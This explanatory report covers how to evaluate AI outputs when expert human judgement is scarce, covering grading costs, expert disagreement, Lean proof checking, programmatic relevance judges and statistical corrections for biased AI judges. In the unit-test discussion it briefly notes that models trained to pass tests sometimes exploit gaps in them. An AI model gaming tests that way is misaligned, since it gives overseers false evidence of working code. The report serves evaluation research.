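# How to scale evaluation of AI outputs when human judgement is scarce

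## Why is human judgement of AI outputs scarce?

Evaluating an AI output, such as an essay, a computer program or a medical answer, means comparing it with a standard and recording a verdict. The verdict may be a pass or a fail, a mark on a scale, or a preference for one answer over another. A computer can do the comparing when a task has one short correct answer. Open-ended work is harder because automatic measures that count matching words miss the meaning of a text and fail when the phrasing changes. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) therefore still treat expert human graders as the gold standard. They also count the cost of those graders among the main bottlenecks in testing large language models, the AI systems that read and write text.

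### What people use verdicts for

Testers measure a model by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and averaging the verdicts. Scattered grading errors do little harm to the average because wrong passes and wrong fails roughly cancel. A grader who is consistently too generous biases the average more, and collecting more verdicts from that grader won't correct it.

Developers also train models on human verdicts. The Alignment Project, an international fund for AI safety research, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in those verdicts. Training tends to amplify such errors because the model learns to produce whatever raters reward, even when they reward it by mistake.

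A benchmark average is little help to someone deciding whether to rely on a single answer. A physician may know that a model is right nine times in ten and still not know whether this answer is correct.

### Ten outputs, scored three ways

Suppose a model answers ten medical questions. A panel of physicians agrees on whether each answer is acceptable (1) or not (0). Another physician and an AI system then grade the same answers separately.

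| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth (the panel) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Human label (one physician) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Proxy score (an AI judge) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 70% |

*Ground truth* is the correct verdict on an output, or the best available substitute, which here is the panel's consensus. A *human label* is one person's recorded verdict. An *AI judge* is a model that scores, grades or compares outputs. A *proxy score* is a less expensive substitute for a human label, usually produced by an AI judge.

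The *agreement rate* is the share of outputs on which the proxy score matches the ground truth. The judge is wrong on outputs 6, 7 and 8, so its agreement rate is 70%. *Judge bias* is the average proxy score minus the average true score, which here is 10 percentage points in the model's favour. Bias can change while the agreement rate stays the same. If the judge had scored output 6 correctly and wrongly passed output 9, its agreement rate would still be 70%, but its bias would be 30 percentage points.

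Both figures also depend on which labels are used as ground truth. A tester who had no panel and used the lone physician's labels instead would report 60% agreement and a 20-point bias for the same judge.

Reliable human judgements of AI outputs are scarce for four reasons. Qualified people are few and expensive, a single judgement can take them hours, some tasks are beyond their ability to judge, and on some questions they disagree with each other. A method can ease one of these problems without easing the others.

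### Experts are few and expensive

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) reports the cost of grading in unusual detail. It describes an OpenAI benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, with deliverables such as slide decks, spreadsheets and design files. People from the relevant occupation read the request and rank two or more unlabelled deliverables. At median wages, a grader's first review of a task cost $86 on average, though according to the paper, people this experienced probably cost more than the median. Each model produced three outputs for each of 220 tasks, and three people graded each output, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At $86 each, these would cost about $170,000, though a grader's later reviews of a familiar task are presumably cheaper.

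The cost of human judgement also depends on how small a difference the judgements must detect. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) considers an organisation that wants to certify, before deployment, that a system's answers meet a quality standard. It shows that the number of expert judgements needed grows with the inverse square of the margin by which the answers beat the standard, and that no procedure can avoid this growth. A better system is therefore cheaper to certify against a fixed standard. By ordinary sampling arithmetic, if 90% of a system's answers are good, it takes roughly 100 judgements to distinguish its lead over an 85% standard from chance, and roughly 400 if the standard is 87.5%. At GDPval's price, those would cost $8,600 and $34,400 respectively.

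Evaluators can't always find enough skilled people, even when they have the money to pay them. METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, measures a model's ability by the length of the software tasks it can complete, where length is the time skilled people need for the same tasks. These people are timed rather than asked to judge the model's outputs, but they come from the same small pool as the people who can judge them. For most of the longer tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR had 286 successful human attempts out of about 460. One of the study's authors, in a comment under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said the human timings cost over $150,000.

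Human judgement is even scarcer for longer tasks. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, estimated that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. He also doubted that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do one. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more have measured human times, and the other 26 have only estimates. METR warns on its running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

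### One verdict can take hours

A first review in GDPval took 109 minutes on average, against 404 minutes to do the whole task. Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what this means for a professional who tries a model once, checks the result, and redoes the work if it falls short. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's working time, R the review time, H the time to do the task by hand, and w the chance that the model's work is good enough. They took w to be the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's deliverable to the human one. For GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, w was 39%. The model alone worked 90 times faster than a person. With review and rework included, the professional finished only 1.12 times faster. With the older GPT-4o, whose w was 12.5%, the professional would have been quicker without it.

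If we ignore the few minutes the model itself takes, the formula implies that trying the model saves time only when w exceeds R/H, which is about 27% here. Even a perfect model would make the job at most H/R, or 3.7, times faster if the professional still checked its work every time. Any further speedup would have to come from checking faster or checking less.

Research outputs take even longer to judge. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. They worked with an original author of each paper to break the replications into a total of 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements, about 416 per paper. An expert who knows the paper should be able to grade each requirement in under 15 minutes, but grading one whole replication attempt by hand took tens of hours. Writing the requirements took several weeks per paper. The Decoder's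 *AI struggles to match human researchers in paper replication test* put human grading at thousands of dollars per paper. The AI judge that Starace and colleagues built costs about $66.

When an evaluation compares models with people, the human attempts can account for most of the expense. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design AI experiments, and recruited 24 researchers to attempt eight tasks, with at least two people per task. Each researcher had up to 120 hours, after 4 to 16 paid hours of background reading. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time (a factor of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). A run by a person cost about thirty times as much as a run by the model.

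### Some work exceeds the judge's competence

More money and time help little if evaluators cannot tell a good output from a bad one. The Alignment Project gives the example of people grading code when they cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the general problem of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot efficiently judge unaided.

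Theoretical physics shows that judgement can be scarce even among specialists. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from experts across the field. Each problem supplies numerical values that turn its algebraic result into hard-to-guess numbers that a computer can check. A world expert in the right speciality could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but experts in neighbouring specialities would need considerably longer. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and programming tools, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost under $3.

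Chandra and colleagues initially marked Astra wrong on several more problems than in the final score. When they took these problems back to the contributors, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was right every time. The experts made these errors even though they were working in their own fields, on problems they had chosen. In a set of 50 problems, each wrong reference answer lowers a perfect solver's score by two percentage points.

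The number of remaining errors is hard to estimate. Checking the cases where a strong model disagrees with the answer key will find many of the key's mistakes, but not those where the model makes the same mistake. Some contributors used AI tools while solving their problems, which may make shared mistakes a little more likely. An automated check after the final runs also found two questions that didn't specify a convention, so more than one answer was defensible.

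Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Experts reviewed 250 physics questions, drawn from four benchmarks, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed at every attempt. They traced 143 of the failures to a defective question or reference answer and 95 to a grader that had rejected a correct answer. Only 12 were the model's own errors. Faulty keys are to be expected among questions that a strong model gets "wrong" every time. Still, most mismatches between the model's answer and the key in this sample came from faults in the benchmark, whereas a mismatch was once good evidence that the model was wrong. On a fifth benchmark, CritPt, the team could review only 56 of 70 problems because too few experts in the required subfields were available.

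### Competent people disagree

Right answers are less settled in much professional work than in physics calculations, which have a right answer even when the answer key is wrong. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) studied 60,896 physician verdicts, each on whether an AI-written medical answer met one stated criterion. Most cases had two graders, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases. In HealthBench's own tests, physicians agreed with one another between 55% and 75% of the time.

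A few harsh or lenient graders account for little of the disagreement between physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion 15.8%, while the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Better questions might help a bit more. The odds that physicians disagreed were about two and a half times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguous, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. But even missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

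Experts also disagree when they judge things other than AI outputs. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall and 48% on borderline cases. GDPval's professional graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an experimental AI judge agreed with them 66% of the time. The five-point gap is a better measure of the judge than the 66%, since no judge can agree 100% of the time with people who disagree among themselves. On such questions ground truth is partly a convention, such as a majority vote, and hiring more experts gives a more precise measure of the disagreement but doesn't remove it. It is an open choice whether a panel of AI judges should reproduce the disagreement or resolve it.

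### Which remedies deserve research money?

Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that AI's abilities are growing quickly while the capacity to check them is not, and he wants Congress to fund public testing. Taylor has a stake in the issue, since he runs an AI company and previously helped set up the US government's AI testing centre, but the figures above mostly support his claim about checking capacity for work that needs expert review.

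Researchers already offer many remedies, including proof checkers, statistical corrections, AI judges, AI assistants for human graders, synthetic test data and models that review their own work. The price of human judgement seems to be the easiest cause of scarcity to address. In several of the cases that Dev and colleagues tested, an AI judge with a simple prompt matched or beat a small group of non-experts at less than a thousandth of the cost. That result relied on essays and answers that experts had already graded. Where no expert can give a trustworthy verdict, or where experts disagree, a cheaper judge produces more scores without establishing that they are right. To decide which methods deserve research money on the evidence so far, a funder therefore has to ask which cause of scarcity each one addresses, how anyone would know that it works, and whether developers would pay for it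 anyway.

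## Which outputs can be checked without anyone's judgement?

A *machine check* is a test, proof checker or measurement that gives a result without anyone's judgement. Where one exists, it can help with all four causes of scarcity, because it usually costs little, runs quickly and gives the same result every time, and it works even on outputs no available expert could assess. But it covers only part of what people want from an output, and sometimes a small part.

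| Check | What a pass establishes | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests for code | The code gives the expected results on the inputs tried | Whether the tests cover the cases that matter, and whether the code is readable and useful |
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the formal statement is the intended one, and whether it matters |
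| Comparison with an original | The output matches the original in the respects compared | Whether the original was right, and whether those respects are the important ones |
| Measured outcome | The measured quantity had a certain value on one occasion | Whether the output caused it, and whether it is the right quantity |

A programmer writes a unit test by recording some inputs and the results the code should give. A computer then runs the code and compares its results with the recorded ones. A sorting function that turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3 passes such a test, but so does a function that always returns 1, 2, 3. More tests would expose the second function, but no practical set of tests covers every input, and models trained to pass tests sometimes exploit the gaps.

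Measured outcomes, such as whether a bridge holds or a forecast comes true, can be closer to what people care about. But they often arrive late, and a single good result may be luck. Taylor points to chip factories, which measure wafers at each production step so that engineers learn which step failed while they can still act. He thinks most AI evaluation resembles a single test at the end of the production line, and that checking already works in mathematics but lags in engineering, biotechnology and defence.

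### Machine-checked proofs

Lean is a programming language in which people or models write theorems and proofs as code. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof. People still have to read the formal statement and decide whether it is the right statement to prove, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out.

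Until recently, few research proofs came in a form that a computer could check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) described its model's research-level proofs as hard to verify without expert review. By the autumn, translating a proof into Lean could take a day. *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October and that the Lean version was ready the next day. The conjecture, which dates from 1991, is roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for brief moments, and it implies two other central conjectures of analysis. The model's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis also went from prose to Lean in a day. The hypothesis was that the work of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula must grow exponentially with the number of variables. For a proof in quantum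 field theory, formal verification was finished four weeks after the prose version was.

A computer can check a proof before any mathematician does, as with Anthropic's proof of Valiant's conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. The determinant and the permanent of a square table of numbers add up the same products and differ only in their plus and minus signs. The determinant is quick to compute. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. miho reported in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* that OpenAI and Anthropic published independent proofs on 23 November 2026. Anthropic's paper runs to 70 pages and its Lean version to about 73,000 lines, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). Two days after the release, Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP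 conjecture?* (2026) noted that no human mathematician had checked Anthropic's proof. Because the proof is also written in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, mathematicians can start by checking the theorem's statement instead of working through all 70 pages before relying on it.

### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Some formal statements are easy to check. In October OpenAI released a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a certain strip. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the theorem's formal statement is nine lines long and takes its definition of the function from Lean's shared library, which leaves little room to rig the statement.

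Statements that need new definitions take more care to formalise. A formal version of VP ≠ VNP must define a circuit, its size and what counts as small, and if any of these definitions is wrong, a valid proof would establish a different theorem. Familiar symbols can also cause mistakes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and someone who forgets this may formalise something other than the textbook claim.

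The formal theorem may also be weaker or narrower than the paper. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended theorem, but with a weaker bound on the running time that still refutes the exponential time hypothesis. In December OpenAI posted six papers on spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and Lean accepted a proof that one exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the papers go further and argue that there are infinitely many.

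At worst, a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, and a valid proof of it establishes nothing. A project on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, includes a theorem that would imply P ≠ NP if its assumptions held. According to the project's documentation, those assumptions are inconsistent as written. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so Lean can accept the proof even though it is no progress towards proving P ≠ NP. The project's status page, Reservoir's *P vs NP* (2026), also labels the key premise of its current approach as unproved.

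An expert can catch such problems in one theorem, but catching them in hundreds at once is harder. OpenAI's release of 6 October covered 372 open problems. Four days later, Leech and colleagues reported that 42% had a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. When a proof has a complete Lean certificate, experts still have to check the formal statement, but this is much less work than checking the proof.

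### Whether the result matters

A result's validity doesn't determine its importance, as the refutation of ETH shows. The refutation changes the theory a great deal, because hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to argue that particular problems are hard, and all of those arguments have now lost their premise. But Szeider calculated that the new algorithm only performs exhaustive search unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with nearly 40,000 digits. No computer could store such a formula, so for now the result makes no computation faster.

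The paper doesn't state the threshold, so a person had to ask the question that Szeider's calculation answers. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the three researchers who proposed ETH, agreed to lead a group with Ryan Williams to examine and explain the disproof. 张 quotes their warning that others must be able to reconstruct the result, question it and build on it. A simpler refutation followed within about a month, described in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026). OpenAI seems to accept that much of the work comes after the proof. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data".

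Proof checkers such as Lean also can't establish who deserves credit for a proof, because they can't detect missing citations. Vidmar (2026) reports in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* that two mathematicians recognised their own arguments, uncited, in proofs that OpenAI released in August with Lean certificates.

### Rebuilding video games from the finished program

Video games are distributed as machine code, which computers can run but people can barely read. In *matching decompilation*, hobbyists write new source code until it compiles to the same machine code as the original. A computer can do the comparison, and the share of code that matches measures progress. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* describes how the website decomp.dev displayed these percentages as progress bars to motivate volunteers.

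Decompiling a moderately sized game used to take a team of volunteers years. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have made it far quicker, and in October 2026 the site's administrator, who goes by Encounter, announced that the site would close. Encounter complained that AI had turned decompilation into "a hollow numbers game" (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*).

A perfect match shows that the new source code reproduces the game, but not that anyone can understand the code. Compilers normally discard variable names, so a line that subtracts "damage" from "health" and a line that subtracts "b" from "a" produce the same machine code, and both pass. Many hobbyists mainly want readable code, because they want to modify the game, look for glitches or preserve the code. Encounter said the new models write more natural code, but only with enough guidance, and still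 wanted people to review it.

The check also works only for the original machine. A port of the game to a different computer has different machine code, so there is nothing to match it against. Encounter complained of people rushing out "barely-functional" ports of games that others were still decompiling.

### Turning a judgement into a program

Computers can check proofs and machine code because the standards are exact. Researchers have also tried to write programs that apply standards that normally need a reader. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) did this for search engines in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*. To evaluate a search engine, people grade how relevant each retrieved text is to a query, and a test collection can need thousands of these grades. An AI judge can supply them, but having a model read every text costs money. Agichtein and colleagues instead had Claude Opus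 5.5 write short grading programs once for each query.

The model receives the query, the official grading guidelines, the usual share of each grade, graded examples from three other queries and a few ungraded texts. It writes three programs independently, each typically about 70 lines long. These use only simple operations such as matching words and finding dates, and cannot call a model. For web passages, each program checks whether the passage is on the subject, contains some answer, contains an exact answer, and is mainly about the query. A fixed formula converts these four yes-or-no results into a grade from 0 to 3. The final grade is the average of the three programs' grades, rounded down.

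For the query "when was the salvation army founded", one program checks for the organisation's name and for a sentence that contains both a founding verb and a key year. A passage that gives the founding date as 1865 gets a 3, the same grade the human assessor gave it. Another passage says only that the name came into use in 1878. The three programs grade it 1, 0 and 1, and the average rounds down to 0, which also matches the assessor's grade.

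The table compares the programs with an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that read the texts itself. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, assigned the human grades. In the last two columns, both methods also received 16 human labels for each query.

| Collection | Programs, no labels | AI judge, no labels | Programs, 16 labels | AI judge, 16 labels |
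|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages 2019 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Web passages 2020 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Web passages 2021 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Web passages 2022 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Web passages 2023 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| News articles | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Covid research | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Without labels, the programs do about as well as the AI judge mainly on the 2019 to 2021 collections, which the team used to develop and pilot the method. They do worse than the judge on long documents. With 16 labels, they do better than the judge on four of the five sets of web passages and about equally well on the fifth, but still do worse on news and Covid research.

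The choice of labels mattered more than the number, and the best sets spread the labels evenly across the grades. On the 2019 to 2021 collections, four labels, one per grade, produced more than half of the gain from 16. Labels for the three passages that best matched the query's keywords made almost no difference, probably because those passages didn't cover all the grades. But picking passages evenly across the grades requires already knowing their grades, as Agichtein and colleagues acknowledge. The results for 16 labels therefore show how much well-chosen labels can help, but there is still no practical way to choose them.

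Writing the programs cost between $0.17 and $0.49 per query, after which grading was free. That makes them cheaper than the AI judge when a query has more than about 200 to 350 texts to grade. The programs also ranked competing search engines in nearly the same order as human grades did, but they were less reliable among the ten best, so an evaluator choosing between leading systems would still need a better method.

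The mistakes are typical of rules used as a proxy for meaning. For the query "what is cold bridging", every program looked for a phrase such as "thermal bridge". One passage explained, without using such a phrase, that heat and cold travel across any part of a wall that isn't insulation. The human assessor gave it a 2 and the programs gave it a 0. Agreement fell to roughly chance level when the team tried a single program for all queries, so most of the agreement comes from rules specific to each query. Corrections based on known errors didn't make grades on new passages more accurate.

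These programs are repeatable, and people can read them, but a pass doesn't guarantee relevance in the way that Lean guarantees a proof is valid, because the model makes a judgement when it writes the rules. The program's score is still a proxy, and only a comparison with human labels can show how good it is.

### How much valued work fits a check?

The cases above suggest a rough ranking of work by how well it can be checked without anyone's judgement. Mathematics ranks highest, although most problems in OpenAI's October release still lacked a complete certificate. Code with a clear specification comes next. The slide decks and medical answers from the previous section rank lowest, because competent people disagree about what makes them good.

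Evaluators can move a task up this ordering by rewriting it, but the new version leaves some things untested. Chandra and colleagues asked for numerical answers, which don't show whether the derivation is clear or even sound. Rewriting may not remove the need for a judge either. Starace and colleagues used pass-or-fail requirements, but someone or something still had to decide whether each one was met.

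A rewrite is most useful when it leaves people with something short to read that contains most of what they care about. For the zeta function proof, people can read a nine-line statement instead of 199 pages of argument. No known statement of a few lines would let a reader skip a business plan. A machine could check the plan's arithmetic and citations, but an evaluator would still have to read it to judge whether it was good.

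## How far can a few human labels be stretched?

When no automated check covers what matters, an evaluator can still collect an AI judge's score for every output and a human label for a few. Averaging the judge's scores takes little human effort but includes the judge's bias, while averaging the few labels gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate. Statisticians have several ways to combine the scores and labels into a better estimate of a model's average score.

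All of these methods treat the human labels as ground truth, so they help when experts are expensive but not when experts can't judge the work.

### Correcting the judge's average

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the judge's average score on many outputs and subtracts an estimate of the judge's bias. People label a random sample of n outputs, and the judge scores those n and N others. Call the average human label H, the judge's average on the labelled outputs P_lab, and its average on the rest P_rest. The corrected score is

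P_rest − (P_lab − H).

The bracketed term is the judge's bias on the labelled outputs. Because people label a random sample, this bias is on average the same as the bias on the other outputs, so the correction is unbiased however bad the judge is.

The estimate still varies with the luck of the sample. Its variance is

Var(proxy)/N + Var(proxy − label)/n,

and the square root of the variance is the standard error. With many proxy scores the first term almost vanishes. The second term stays, because only n outputs reveal the bias. If the judge and the human graders often disagree, the second term can exceed Var(label)/n, the variance of the labels' plain average, and the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge.

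A tuned version removes this risk by giving the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

H + λ(P_rest − P_lab).

With λ = 1 this equals the first formula, and with λ = 0 it is the labels alone. The bracket now compares the outputs that people didn't label with those they did. If the judge's scores are lower on the labelled outputs, people probably drew a hard sample, and the formula raises the estimate. The best λ is Cov(label, proxy) / ((1 + n/N) Var(proxy)), which gives a variance of

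(Var(label)/n) × (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)),

where ρ is the correlation between labels and proxy scores. The second factor is never above 1, so at the best λ the tuned estimate is never less precise than the labels alone. In practice the evaluator has to estimate λ from the data, which costs a little precision when labels are very few.

Suppose 80% of a model's outputs are good, so its true score is 80%. A judge passes 95% of the good outputs and rejects 73% of the bad ones, which gives a correlation of 0.7 between its verdicts and human labels. People label 200 outputs, and the judge scores those 200 and another 10,000. By chance, the labelled outputs are slightly worse than average, so people pass 77% of them and the judge passes 79%. The judge passes 81.4% of the other 10,000.

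| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 77.0% | 2.8 points |
| Proxy scores alone | 81.4% | 0.4 points |
| Plain correction | 79.4% | 2.2 points |
| Tuned correction (λ = 0.70) | 78.7% | 2.0 points |

Using the proxy scores alone gives the smallest standard error, but that error leaves out the judge's bias of 1.4 points, so the 95% interval of 80.6% to 82.2% misses the true score. The tuned correction is as precise as about 385 human labels, 1.9 times as many as people supplied.

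More proxy scores would barely help, since even an unlimited number would raise the factor only to 1.96. The ceiling is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the proxy scores and the human labels. A correlation of 0.5 gives a ceiling of 1.3, and 0.9 gives 5.3. A judge can therefore save at most a fraction ρ² of the labels.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that no unbiased method gets more out of a random sample of pass-or-fail labels than the tuned correction does. They also proved that the correction can at most halve the number of labels needed when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, meaning that the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true score.

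Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. A judge that passed everything would agree with the ground truth on 90% of outputs but provide no information. Another judge with 90% agreement may provide some information, but only a limited amount. Let b be the model's true score, and let r be the probability that an output is good given its proxy score.

1. Once the judge has scored an output, the variance left in its label is r(1 − r).
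2. Someone who guessed "good" with probability r would be wrong with probability 2r(1 − r), which is twice that variance.
3. If the judge's agreement rate is no higher than b, no way of guessing from its scores beats guessing "good" every time, which is wrong 1 − b of the time. The variance left over is therefore at least (1 − b)/2 on average.
4. The labels' total variance is b(1 − b), so at least 1/(2b) of it is left over. That caps ρ² at 1 − 1/(2b), and the gain at a factor of 2b.

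The factor approaches 2 only for a nearly perfect model, and it is 1.6 for a model that scores 80%. The judge in the worked example exceeded 1.6 because it agrees with people on 91% of outputs, well above the model's 80%.

The proof assumes that people label a random sample and that the correction doesn't model how the judge's errors vary from prompt to prompt. The condition on accuracy fits tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. A judge that reports a probability instead of a pass or fail does somewhat better, but Dorner and colleagues proved that the same cap still applies to the tuned correction.

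Their experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they used the judge's own answers as the answer key. The factor was below two, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, experts and GPT-4 each picked the better of two chatbot replies. The factor came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it.

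Splitting the test by subject didn't change much. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor was below two in all 57 MMLU subjects. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the stronger model, judged GPT-4, six subjects had a factor above two.

### Why high agreement doesn't protect a ranking

A high rate of agreement with human labels, which evaluators often cite to justify an AI judge, doesn't guarantee that the judge ranks models correctly, because its biases can differ between models even when its agreement rate doesn't. With 90% agreement on every model, a judge could give 75% to a model whose true score is 85% and 80% to one whose true score is 70%. Even with 99% agreement on every model, the order is only guaranteed for models more than two points apart, and leading models are often closer than that.

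A judge's bias can change the ranking of models if it differs between models, but not if it is the same for all of them. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions against its own answers, 80 of which are right. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more, so their true scores are 85% and 90%. The judge marks the extra correct answers as mistakes because they differ from its own, so it gives A 95% and B 90%.

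Dorner and colleagues reproduced this with GPT-4, which answers 84% of MMLU questions correctly. They had it mark Claude Sonnet and two invented versions of Sonnet with some of the wrong answers corrected, and it ranked the three in reverse order. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B, with 79% accuracy, scrambled the order of the ten best models. But a simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, and otherwise chose a wrong answer at random, kept the order almost intact, because its errors did not depend on which model it was judging.

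Labels for each model's own outputs remove the bias, and with enough of them we can rank the models correctly. But a judge like the one in the yes-or-no example barely helps. When the evaluated model gets right everything the judge does and more, using the judge is equivalent to having at most 12.5% more labels.

### What the correction has saved in practice

*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested the tuned correction on three kinds of model. For five image-recognition models, it used each model's own confidence as the proxy score, and the estimates were as precise as if there had been about 50% more labels. The gain was similar for models that predict the effects of protein mutations, with another protein model as the proxy. In the protein test, the plain correction did worse than the labels alone, a failure that tuning prevents.

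The third test is closest to the problem of judging open-ended work. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. Boyeau and colleagues took 16,000 votes on 20 models, hid most of the votes, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Combining its judgments with the remaining votes gave estimates as precise as 20% to 25% more human votes would have given. Across the judges they tried, the gain ranged from 20% to 35%. With a gain of 25%, an evaluator can get the same precision with a fifth fewer labels.

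So the measured savings on chat are well short of the theoretical half, but still larger than those from older proxies. Dorner and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which the same kind of correction, applied to automatic word-matching measures, gained only about 10%.

Even modest savings can be worthwhile when labels are expensive. One of the certification examples above needed 400 expert judgements, costing $34,400. With 10,000 proxy scores that had a correlation of 0.7 with the expert judgements, about 208 expert judgements would be enough, saving about $16,500. But 0.7 is optimistic for professional work. GDPval's experimental judge agreed with human graders 66% of the time. If its errors were evenly balanced and the models were about equally good, the correlation would be roughly 0.3 and the saving about 10%.

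### Correcting from known error rates

Epidemiologists have long corrected for imperfect medical tests in another way. They measure a test's *sensitivity*, which for an AI judge is the share of good outputs it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of bad outputs it rejects. If the judge passes a share p of all outputs, the true score is

(p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

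For the judge in the worked example this is (0.814 + 0.73 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.73 − 1), or 80%.

This formula may let an evaluator reuse old labels. A judge's bias depends on the model's score even when the judge's error rates stay fixed. The example judge overstates the score by 1.4 points for a model that scores 80%, but by 11 points for one that scores 50%. An evaluator who measured the bias on the weaker model and subtracted it from the stronger model's proxy score would report 70% instead of 80%. The error-rate formula gives 80% whichever model supplied the labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend the formula for this reason in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

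The correction adds noise, because its divisor is less than 1 for any imperfect judge and so magnifies every error in the measured rates. With 200 labels, the example judge gives a standard error of about 2.9 points, slightly worse than the 2.8 from the labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out the condition under which a corrected judge beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case of a model that scores 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met that condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

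In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that in large samples the error-rate formula is less precise than even the plain correction unless the judge is perfect. Fitting the same error rates to all the data by maximum likelihood is as precise as the tuned correction, so the problem is the formula rather than the use of error rates.

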